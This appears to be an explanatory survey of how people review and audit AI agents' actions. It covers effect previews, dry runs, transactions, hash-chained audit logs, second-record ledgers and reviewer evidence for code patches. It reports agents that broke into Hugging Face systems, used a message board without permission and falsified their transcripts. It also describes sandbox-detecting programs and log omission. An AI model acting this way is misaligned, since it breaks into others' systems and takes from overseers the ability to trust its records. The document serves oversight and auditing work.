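The median effects report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording. A report this short can still be enough for a decision. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver took this as a sign of data loss and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. But the file sizes didn't show which tables were gone, or whether the migration was supposed to remove them.

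For small text files, the report includes the lines that changed. When the researchers removed those lines, harmful outcomes on the hidden-damage tasks rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from files the tool had overwritten. A deleted file is obvious in a list of changes, but an overwritten one looks much like any other edited file.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on their own tasks and on SABER, a collection of 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a user's request causes harm.

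| Result | Caper | Best of the six other systems | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes on SABER | 6.7% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| Harmful outcomes on the hidden-damage tasks | 7.8% | 35.3% | 71.6% |

Caper blocked only one of the 102 safe twins. But on SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval (57.4%), because with Caper it more often gave up or stopped to ask the user.

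The 35.3% figure for YoloFS includes damage that was still staged, which a user could have rejected. The comparison reproduced YoloFS's lists of changes and its undo commands, but not its permission requests. The agent undid at least one change in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those runs ended in damage. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in damage. Showing an agent the effects of its own command therefore helps if the agent acts on them, but the agent often doesn't.

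The researchers ran the same agent in Claude Code with auto mode's classifier and then with Caper in its place, using the same model as the approver both times, so little changed except the evidence. Harmful outcomes on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% with the classifier to 6.9% with Caper. The comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers replaced the classifier's usual model with one from OpenAI.

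Caper's approver was a language model in every test, so these results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. In the hidden-damage tasks, the harm was always a deleted or overwritten file, which the effects report shows clearly. Results could be worse for harm that is harder to recognise.

### Predicted and observed effects

Wu and colleagues also tested predicting what a command will do, which needs no snapshot or sandbox. A language model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and wrote a prediction of the command's effects. The approver received this prediction instead of the effects report.

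| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The request, session and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations. The second column shows four tasks against eight, a difference that could easily be chance. But predictions didn't help the approver recognise harmless commands. It still blocked well over half of the safe twins, including every one that used a compiled program, because the predicting model couldn't read the compiled code. A person working from such predictions would face the same difficulty as with Weng's analyser, which marked most ordinary commands as uninspectable.

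A competent approver still has to judge the observed effects. When the researchers used a weaker model as the approver, the effects report reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently became more willing to allow commands in general, including some that the report showed to be harmful.

Prediction works better when an action's effect is fixed and well understood, as with sharing a document. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a system called Sentinel that keeps a map of an organisation's people, documents and access restrictions. Before an agent shares, emails or deletes something, Sentinel copies the map, applies the action to the copy, and checks whether the result breaks any of seven rules.

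In one example, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR staff and managers may see. A dry run would accurately list three files and one recipient, and the user would probably approve the action. Sentinel can block it because its map contains the restriction.

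Sentinel was correct on 93.0% of the test cases, compared with 68.8% for a check of content alone. However, Wu and Gong created the map along with the test, so it contained the restrictions that the rules depended on. A real organisation's records would probably have gaps, and a prediction based on them would have the same gaps.

### Plans, dry runs and transactions

System administrators already preview changes that could take a service offline. HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates and changes servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform previews these changes by reading the current state of the existing resources, comparing it with the configuration, and calculating which changes would make the two match, without making any of them. Users can skip reading the current state to save time, but HashiCorp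 warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong, because Terraform ignores changes made outside Terraform.

Terraform can save a plan to a file and carry it out later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform will then make only the changes listed in that plan. If the user doesn't save the plan, Terraform calculates a new one when it applies the changes, and the new plan may differ from the one the user reviewed. An organisation that lets an agent use Terraform could therefore have people review the saved plan and have the harness apply that same file. The file needs protection because it contains any passwords in the configuration as readable text.

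Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, handles a dry-run request almost exactly like a real one (Kubernetes, 2019). The server fills in missing settings, checks that the request is valid, and passes it through admission controllers, which are programs that can reject or alter a request. It then returns the result without storing it. A reviewer can therefore see changes that the organisation's own controllers would make to the agent's request, which a comparison run on the agent's side would miss.

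Even a dry run can have side effects. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, gives the example of the quota controller, which adjusts the remaining capacity with each request. Controllers therefore have to know when a request is only a dry run. The server rejects a dry run unless all the admission controllers have declared that it will cause no side effects.

A Kubernetes dry run also stops before the server stores the request. According to the documentation for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, no programs start, the software that would carry out the change does nothing, and the server contacts no external systems. A reviewer learns that Kubernetes would accept a new version of a website, but not whether that version would start.

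A database transaction comes closer to the real action, because the database actually makes the change but keeps it provisional. Suppose the film editor keeps a catalogue of clips in a database, and the agent wants to remove old entries:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM clips WHERE last_changed < '2026-04-10'
RETURNING path;      -- lists the 214 entries it deleted
ROLLBACK;            -- or COMMIT, to make the deletion final
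```

The editor can read the list before anything is final, and `COMMIT` then keeps the change the editor has just seen. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, groups uncommitted transactions with email drafts and queued messages, since software can drop any of these before they take effect.

For this to work as a review, the harness has to control the `COMMIT`, or the agent could issue it without waiting. An open transaction can also lock entries that other programs need, so this method is better for quick decisions than for ones left overnight. The transaction covers only the database, so if the agent also deleted the video files, `ROLLBACK` would restore the catalogue but not the footage.

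### When something changes after the preview

A preview can be accurate when the system makes it but wrong by the time the action runs. HashiCorp warns that this can happen when developers send plans out for review, because a colleague may change the same servers in the meantime.

One solution is to save the result of the preview and act on exactly that. Terraform does this with a saved plan, and a system could do the same with the film editor's 214 paths. Using the saved list prevents deletions that weren't in the preview, but the list can go out of date. If the editor started using one of the old clips again after the preview, the system would still delete it.

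Caper avoids the gap by never running the command a second time. The approver judges changes already made in the container, and approval keeps them. YoloFS also commits the changes the user reviewed, but they may have been waiting for hours. If another agent has changed the same file in the meantime, someone has to reconcile the two versions. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools.

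The system can also check, just before the action takes effect, whether anything relevant has changed. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, use such a check to make agents faster. While an agent waits for a slow tool, their system guesses what the agent will do next and runs those actions early, in isolated copies of the workspace. It may use an early result only if running the action now would give the same one. To find out, it records the version of every file that the action read, and every file that it looked for and didn't find. It then applies four conditions:

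```
use the early result only if
    the agent has now asked for exactly this action,
    and everything the action read is unchanged,
    and the recorded output is intact,
    and the recorded effects can still be applied
```

In one session, the system ran an early syntax check on `src/logic.js`, and the agent then edited that file. The second condition failed, so the system discarded the result and ran the check again.

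An approval system could use the same method to mark a preview as out of date. The UT Austin design for the make-up quiz already rechecks its preconditions before acting, but someone has to choose those preconditions in advance. Yu and colleagues instead trace an action's dependencies as it runs, so they can catch one that nobody listed.

For the film editor's command, the check would have to include the date as well as the file versions, because a clip can pass the age limit overnight even if nobody has touched it.

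### What a list of changed files leaves out

Some effects don't appear in a comparison of files. In one SABER task, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a script meant to check the project's dependencies. The script read a file of passwords and tried to contact three outside addresses. It changed no files, so its diff was empty. Caper's approver blocked the script because the effects report also covered reads and connections.

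Caper runs commands without a network, so the effects report shows only that a command tried to connect, and to what destination. A program that can't connect may stop early, and the report then won't show what it would have done next. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The program being tested could then continue, but it would be acting on a made-up reply.

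Downloads are easier to preview than uploads. If the sandbox lets an agent download software packages from an approved source, they end up in the container, and a rollback removes them. An upload puts a copy on someone else's computer, which a rollback can't remove. On SABER, the staged runs of YoloFS ended in slightly more harm than runs without any approval (21.2% against 19.7%), which Wu and colleagues attribute to passwords that had already left the container. YoloFS's permission requests are meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the comparison left them out.

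Other effects come later. Suppose the film editor's agent decides to keep the disk tidy by adding this line to the computer's schedule:

```
0 3 * * 0  find ~/video -type f -mtime +180 -delete
```

The agent's change adds one line that makes the computer delete old files from `~/video` every Sunday at three in the morning. The diff is complete, but it shows only the added line and no deleted clips, so the editor has to work out what the line will do in the coming months. Caper's approver has instructions to look for changes that take effect at a later build, installation or startup, so this part of the review again depends on judgement.

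A program's effects may also change from one run to the next, depending on the time, chance or its surroundings, and Caper observes only one run. An attacker could write a program that detects a sandbox and does nothing harmful there, or could divide the damage among several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not include such attackers in their tests, so their results apply to mistakes and to harmful tools that are not designed to avoid detection.

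### A dry run that the agent wrote

Agents often write a script for a job instead of using an existing command, and they may give it a dry-run option. The film editor's agent might write this:

```python
if dry_run:
    for f in old_exports(folder):
        print("Would delete", f)
else:
    for f in old_files(folder):
        f.unlink()          # deletes the file
```

The dry run lists only old exports, but the real run deletes every old file, including the raw footage. This bug could easily arise if the agent wrote the dry run first and later changed the deletion code. The editor would see real program output, and the harness log would confirm that the program ran. But the agent decided what the program would print, so the output is as much a self-report as the sentence "I will delete only old exports". Zhong and colleagues similarly point out that a user who approves `python3 setup.py`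 authorises whatever code the script contains.

The `find` command with `-ls` is better evidence. The agent chooses the arguments, but people who had nothing to do with the task wrote the program. It selects files in the same way whether it lists or deletes them, and the editor or the harness can check that the listing and deleting commands differ only in the last word. Terraform and Kubernetes provide similarly independent previews.

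When only the agent's script exists, the harness can ignore the script's dry-run option and run the real deletion on staged files. If the script deletes `harbour/raw/clip_0031.mov`, the clip appears in the list of changes, whatever the script printed.

### Which actions can be previewed

Fareed lists three kinds of action that software can safely run before knowing whether it will need them: those with no side effects, those whose effects it can hold back, and those that leave the same final result when repeated with corrected input. The last kind is safe for Fareed's purpose because the later run overwrites the earlier mistake. That doesn't help a reviewer who may want to prevent the action entirely. For example, deleting a folder twice has the same result as deleting it once, but the first deletion already removes the folder.

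For a reviewer, the important questions are whether the system can hold back the effects and whether it can observe all of them.

| Action | What a preview can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files on the computer | The actual changes, if the command runs on staged files | What a changed file will cause later |
| Changing a database | The actual changes, in an open transaction | Effects on other systems |
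| Changing cloud resources | A list of planned changes | Whether the new resources will work |
| Sending an email | The exact message, recipients and attachments, held as a draft | What the recipients will do with it |
| Calling an outside service that offers no preview | The request | What the service will do |
| Reading a secret | The file that the program is trying to open | What the agent will do with the contents |

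A preview of changes to local files can therefore be nearly complete. For the actions in the last two rows, an approval system can show only the request before it lets the action proceed.

To test whether a preview system is accurate, researchers could take a random sample of ordinary agent actions and make two identical copies of the workspace for each. They would produce a preview in one copy and run the action in the other, where an independent recorder would list all connections and all changes to files and databases. They would then count the effects the preview missed and, separately, the effects it showed that never happened. The second count is needed because a system that predicted every possible kind of damage would miss nothing and still be useless. Safe twins serve a similar purpose in tests of the approver's decisions.

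A random sample might contain few difficult cases, so the researchers would also have to plant some, such as a delayed deletion, a silent read of a password, or a file that changes between the preview and the action. Yu and colleagues used both methods to test their own system. They audited 4,010 of its decisions about early results and found no wrongful acceptances, so they calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrongful acceptances is below 0.075%.

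They then planted 20 hidden dependencies, including a folder that someone renames after the early run and output that depends on the clock. The system caught all 20. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that misses one in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time. The researchers also chose the dependencies themselves, and a system can pass its designers' tests and still miss common cases, as Weng's first analyser did.

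## Whether an audit trail can be complete as well as unaltered

Suppose the film editor approved the deletion and looks for the harbour footage four months later. By then Claude Code has, by default, deleted the session's transcript, and the editor doesn't remember the prompt. If someone kept an audit trail, it would show the editor what the agent deleted and who allowed it.

An audit trail has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if the system recorded every relevant action. Standard cryptography can reveal altered entries. Completeness is harder to show, because an unrecorded action leaves nothing in the trail to check.

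### What an entry needs

A useful entry for the deletion might look like this:

```
id:             vid-0412
time:           14:32:08, 7 October 2026
who:            clean-up agent, version 2.1, acting for the editor
action:         delete files
arguments:      214 paths, in an attached list
authorisation:  approval ap-77, given by the editor at 14:31:50
result:         214 files deleted, no errors
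```

Without the arguments, the editor couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted exports or footage. Without the agent's identity, nobody could distinguish its actions from those of a person using the same account. The times show that the approval came before the deletion. If other systems record the same identifier, an investigator can match their records without guessing from the times.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records more than this. It stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since the two can differ. It also stores the approval prompt the person saw, the results of automatic policy checks, the sources the agent consulted, the versions of the agent and its tools, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. The editor could read the stored prompt to check whether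 it mentioned any raw footage.

The system leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning differs between models and raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, include it when the harness supplies it, so that an organisation can check afterwards whether the agent kept to its task. Their design also links each session's log to the code the session produced, because a saved code change doesn't normally show which session it came from.

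### Four places to record

| Where | What a record there contains | What it misses | Storage and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | The user's request, tool calls, approvals and returned output | What a program does once it is running; anything the harness fails to write | Whole conversations, which may contain passwords and private text |
| The operating system | Programs that start and files that change | The user's request; effects on other computers | A large number of small events, including the user's own activity |
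| A network gateway | The destination and time of each message, and its contents if the gateway can read them | Changes on the local disk; traffic that takes another route | Copies or hashes of messages, including private ones |
| The receiving service | The request that arrived and what the service did with it | Everything the agent did elsewhere | Little extra, since the service already has the request |

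The best place to record an action depends on the action. An operating-system record is best for the local deletion, since a network gateway would have recorded only the agent's traffic with the model. If the agent had emailed a clip to a client, a mail gateway would have recorded the recipient and the attachment, while the operating system might have recorded only that a program opened a connection.

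Protecting entries against alteration takes little storage or time. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues added 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event. The contents of the entries take up more space and create most of the privacy risk. To reduce that risk, the system encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. However, all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, so a court that forced the operator to hand over that key could read every event in the batch.

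### A chain of three entries

Many systems protect a log with a hash chain. They compute each entry's hash, or digital fingerprint, from the entry itself and the hash before it:

```
hash of entry n = hash(entry n, hash of entry n−1)
```

Here is a chain for the film editor's session, with invented, shortened hashes:

```
    entry                        previous   hash
1   list old files in ~/video    none       7a1c
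2   delete 214 files             7a1c       e05b
3   check free disk space        e05b       39d4
```

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "delete 12 files". Its hash becomes b812, which doesn't match the e05b stored in entry 3, so a program that recomputes the chain will detect the edit. But that person could also replace e05b with b812 and recompute the last hash. The chain would be consistent again, though it would end in 60fe instead of 39d4.

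The editor can detect this only if someone else kept a copy of the old final hash, called a checkpoint. If a backup company stored 39d4 on the day of the deletion, a chain that ends in 60fe cannot be the original.

A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it, so frequent checkpoints leave less time for undetected changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed in advance on whom to trust. Publishing one checkpoint for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. For audits within one company, they think it is enough to use storage that doesn't allow rewriting. In their tests, the full system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people conflicting versions of the log.

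Now suppose the harness never recorded the deletion:

```
    entry                        previous   hash
1   list old files in ~/video    none       7a1c
2   check free disk space        7a1c       c4f0
```

Every hash is correct. The backup company would have stored c4f0, so the checkpoint matches too. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the harness gives the disk check the number 2. If the harness had recorded the deletion and someone had removed the entry later, the old checkpoint would have exposed the removal, but no checkpoint covers an entry that never existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects only the events that reach it.

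### A chain that verified 28 false records

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes from whatever it had written.

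The researchers kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they recorded at both points. All traffic with the model had to pass through a proxy program, which stored every request and reply. On the computer, they logged every program that started and every file that changed.

They then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything in the ledger that was missing from the log was an omission, and anything only in the log was a fabrication or an alteration, except for a short list of texts that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages. This comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

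That was an easy test, since Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified. For a harder one, they finalized their rules before running three harnesses a total of 84 times with a different model, and then altered copies of 66 of the logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, and its check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 original logs. In another test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. The researchers then read those logs and added exemptions, which reduced the false alarms to one. An auditor applying the method to an unfamiliar harness could face many false alarms at first.

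The ledger also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, either for this reason or for one other. Because the harness had rejected these calls, their absence doesn't affect a review of what changed on the disk, but it removes evidence of what the model tried to do.

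Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. Twenty people read altered and unaltered logs, with three people reading each log. By majority vote, they judged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones to be altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. It did worse at detecting replies that aider had left out, flagging 7 of the 14 logs with missing replies and 5 of 13 faithful logs.

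A harness can also give the model false information, and then the record of model traffic contains the same falsehood as the log. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The record of programs still contained the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change.

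Whoever operates the ledger could falsify it too. Model providers may keep their own copies, and the researchers retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. But these copies cover only what passed between the harness and the model, so they wouldn't include the name of a file that a program deleted by itself.

A second record of this kind needs about as much space as the log it is used to check. Few organisations seem to have one. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. A second model from another company also found none.

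### Checking a claim about emails

A company may need its audit trail to support a particular claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional business, similar to a law firm, whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The business claims that "a person approves every external email".

Zhao makes this checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email needed a permission from the firm's authorisation server, called a grant, that named the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person had to approve the grant before the agent sent the email. The agent logs its actions, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. Separate teams supply the server and gateway logs, and Zhao assumes that neither the agent nor the people who run it can alter these logs.

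The records support the claim if they cover every email the claim is about and each one met the policy. They contradict it if they show even one that broke the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor says which record is missing.

| Email | Agent log | Authorisation log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved that grant for this recipient and file | Delivered, with matching recipient and file | Met the policy |
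| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat interface, but no grant | Complete for the period, with no matching grant | Delivered, with a matching file | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant and no shared identifier | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the claim for March. For tx-31, the lost log may have contained a valid grant, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. The fourth email is missing from the agent's log, although the log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell which happened.

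The confirmation logged for tx-23 shows only that the agent's interface registered a confirmation under someone's account. It doesn't prove authorisation, because that same interface wrote the entry. A grant ties a signed-in person's approval to one recipient and one file, in a record the agent cannot write to. Neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood. The user may even have clicked and meant to approve the email. In that case, a person did approve it in the everyday sense, but the firm still broke its policy.

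The claim that an agent sent no email without a grant is much easier to contradict than to support. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without a grant and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't. Zhao proves from this that signatures and checkpoints on the agent's log can never be enough to support the claim. The auditor needs a record, kept by someone else, in which a third email would appear.

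The proof assumes that outside systems accurately record whatever passes through them. Even an accurate mail gateway would miss a file that the agent uploaded to a website. Zhao invented the records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

### Receipts from the receiving service

A firm's mail gateway still belongs to the firm. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should provide the record instead. In this design, called Sello, the agent presents an access token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and response, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public log.

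Suppose the film editor's agent deletes clips from an online storage service. The service signs a receipt with a key the agent doesn't have, so the agent can't forge or change it. The editor could find the receipt even if the agent's own log didn't mention the deletion, but would need a copy of the request to learn which clips it covered, since the receipt contains only a hash. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond of the service's computing time, not counting the time to send it to the public log.

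If the storage service doesn't take part, the deletion produces no receipt, and the editor sees the same empty result as if the agent had done nothing. The original deletion from the local disk also produces no receipt, because no outside service received a request. In May 2026, Figuera reported zero adoption and saw no reason for services to join without regulation or a commercial incentive. A partial set of receipts can still disprove a statement such as "I deleted nothing from the online storage", but can't confirm it.

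Even if every service took part, whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. Owners could guard against this by searching the whole log themselves, or by having services publish receipts in several independent logs. Owners would still depend on the services' honesty, because a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. Even with encryption, anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token.

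### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* gives the purposes of these logs, which include identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to recognise its limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as Zhao summarises it.

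These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028. An agent that assesses job applicants might well count as high-risk, but the film editor's clean-up agent probably wouldn't.

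As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore have all the logs the article requires and still be unable to show that a person approved every email. A log of confirmations doesn't show that overseers understood the system's limitations either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

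Zhao also compares the guidance that standards bodies had published by September 2026. A draft by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. But its minimum fields include only the requested action and not the action's arguments, so an auditor with only those fields could learn that an agent sent an email but not to whom. Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, asks developers to log these arguments.

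The US standards agency NIST has two relevant drafts. One covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step. In the other, on evaluating AI systems, NIST warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for what people want to know. Zhao recommends that future guidance name a second system to record each type of consequential action, and that organisations routinely compare the two records.

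### What outside investigators had after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they used.

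Both main sources came from OpenAI. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had used without permission. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. OpenAI provided more data when the investigators asked for it, but the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later added transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not the transcripts showed those signs.

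To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps. This is a one-way version of the comparison Dai and colleagues made, because it can reveal a message without a matching transcript but not an action that left no message on the board. METR also found that agents had communicated in other places, though probably much less.

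The investigators also couldn't be sure that the records were unaltered. In just over 7% of the transcripts, the agent had arranged for the record to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. If another organisation had stored a checkpoint before the agents gained those permissions, investigators could have used it to determine whether anyone changed the earlier messages.

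The transcripts match a separate report from Hugging Face on one fact, that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but they had no outside copy to compare them with. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while.

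### Showing that nothing is missing

Nobody can show that a trail contains everything an agent did, but an organisation can make a good case that it is complete for one type of action over a fixed period, such as every file deletion in `~/video` in October. It first has to make sure that the agent can only perform the action through a recorder it doesn't control. In their 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. For the film editor, an administrator could run the agent under its own user account and have the operating system log every deletion by that account.

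The recorder should also write an entry at regular intervals while the agent is idle. Otherwise an idle hour looks the same as an hour when the recorder was off.

If two systems record the same type of action separately, comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Biologists use this calculation to estimate the size of animal populations:

```
estimated total = (entries in A × entries in B) ÷ entries in both
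```

Suppose the harness log contains 90 emails, the gateway log contains 80, and 72 appear in both. The estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72, or 100. The two logs together contain 98 different emails, so about two are probably missing from both. The estimate works only if emails missing from one log are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the other. A power cut that stops both recorders would break that assumption, and so would an agent that deliberately avoids them.

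Testers can check the recorders more directly by carrying out actions themselves and then looking for them in the trail. They should use every route the agent could take, including scripts that start other programs. If 300 randomly chosen test deletions all appear, the testers can be 95% confident that the trail misses fewer than 1% of deletions of that kind. This result is weak evidence of how well the trail would record an agent that tries to avoid the recorders, so some testers should try to delete files without leaving an entry.

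Zhao suggests testing the auditors. Researchers would start with a complete set of records containing known violations, remove some entries or a whole independent log, and re-sign the shortened log. They would then count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" when the evidence is gone.

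## Which evidence helps reviewers decide correctly

A reviewer may make the wrong decision even with an accurate preview and a complete log. To find out which evidence helps, researchers must keep the reviewer and the agent's work the same and change only what the reviewer sees. Guo and colleagues did this with patches, the code changes that coding agents submit to fix a reported problem. All six of their reviewers were language models, so the experiment is better evidence of what each kind of material reveals than of how people would use it.

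For each patch, the reviewer read the problem report and some evidence, then answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". The researchers used the project's official tests, which the agent had not seen, to decide whether the patch was correct. They then calculated two rates:

```
catch rate     = defective patches rejected ÷ all defective patches
over-rejection = acceptable patches rejected ÷ all acceptable patches
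```

Suppose the film editor reviews 100 actions, 20 of them harmful, and refuses 15 of the harmful ones and 8 of the other 80. The catch rate is 75% and the over-rejection rate is 10%. Both rates need to be measured, because an editor who refused everything would catch every harmful action but get no work out of the agent.

### A patch that looked right

Django is a framework for building websites in the language Python. One of its database filters, `isnull`, should accept only the values `True` and `False`, and an agent had to make Django reject everything else. It added this check:

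```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The agent had edited the right part of the code, and the check seems to do exactly what the report asked for. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check lets 1 through. The patch failed the official test and therefore counted as defective.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged this patch five times with each kind of evidence. It accepted the patch every time when it saw only the diff, and rejected it every time when it saw the official test result.

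The diff also contained a test the agent had written, which passes the number 1 to the filter and expects an error. The test would have exposed the mistake if it had run, but when the agent tried to run it, the test program found no tests, and the agent finished anyway. A reviewer who saw the test in the diff might well have assumed that it passed.

An agent's own test is usually less helpful than this, even when it runs. An agent that doesn't account for 1 being equal to `True` in Python might test the filter with the word "yes", which the check does reject. The test would pass because the agent made the same mistake about Python in both the code and the test. For this reason, Guo and colleagues had a different model write the tests for their reviewers.

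Missing behaviour was the most common defect. Of 154 patches by the model GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, and 76 of those left out something the task required. A diff is poor evidence of such a defect because it shows only what the agent changed.

### More evidence and better evidence

Reviewers who saw only the diff accepted too many defective patches. Among the 32 patches that the researchers used to design the study, Llama accepted all nine that left something out, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, caught only 27% of defects. They rejected almost no good patches because they accepted nearly everything.

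With the full trace, none of the six reviewers achieved its best balance of the two rates, and one caught only 17% of the omissions. A trace shows only the steps the agent took, so the reviewer still has to think of the missing step.

Guo and colleagues also had software organise the evidence. The software matched the changed code to the requirements, listed the agent's attempts at testing and flagged possible gaps, but didn't check whether the gaps were real. With this material, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects in the design set but rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

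The software's warnings explain much of this. Two further sets contained 61 correct patches, and the software flagged one of them because it edited a test file and contained words such as "array" and "hello". Similar warnings appeared beside good and bad patches, so they made the reviewer more suspicious in general without helping it tell the two apart. Three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches.

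| Evidence | Who decided | Patches | Catch rate | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | GPT-4.1 | 32 (design set) | 27% | About 0% |
| Organised but unchecked | GPT-4.1 | 32 (design set) | 91% | 86% |
| Organised but unchecked | GPT-4.1 | 122 | 69% | 62% |
| Official test results | GPT-4.1 | 122 | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic checks, including generated tests | The checks, then Llama 3.1 8B | 121 | 76% | 66% |
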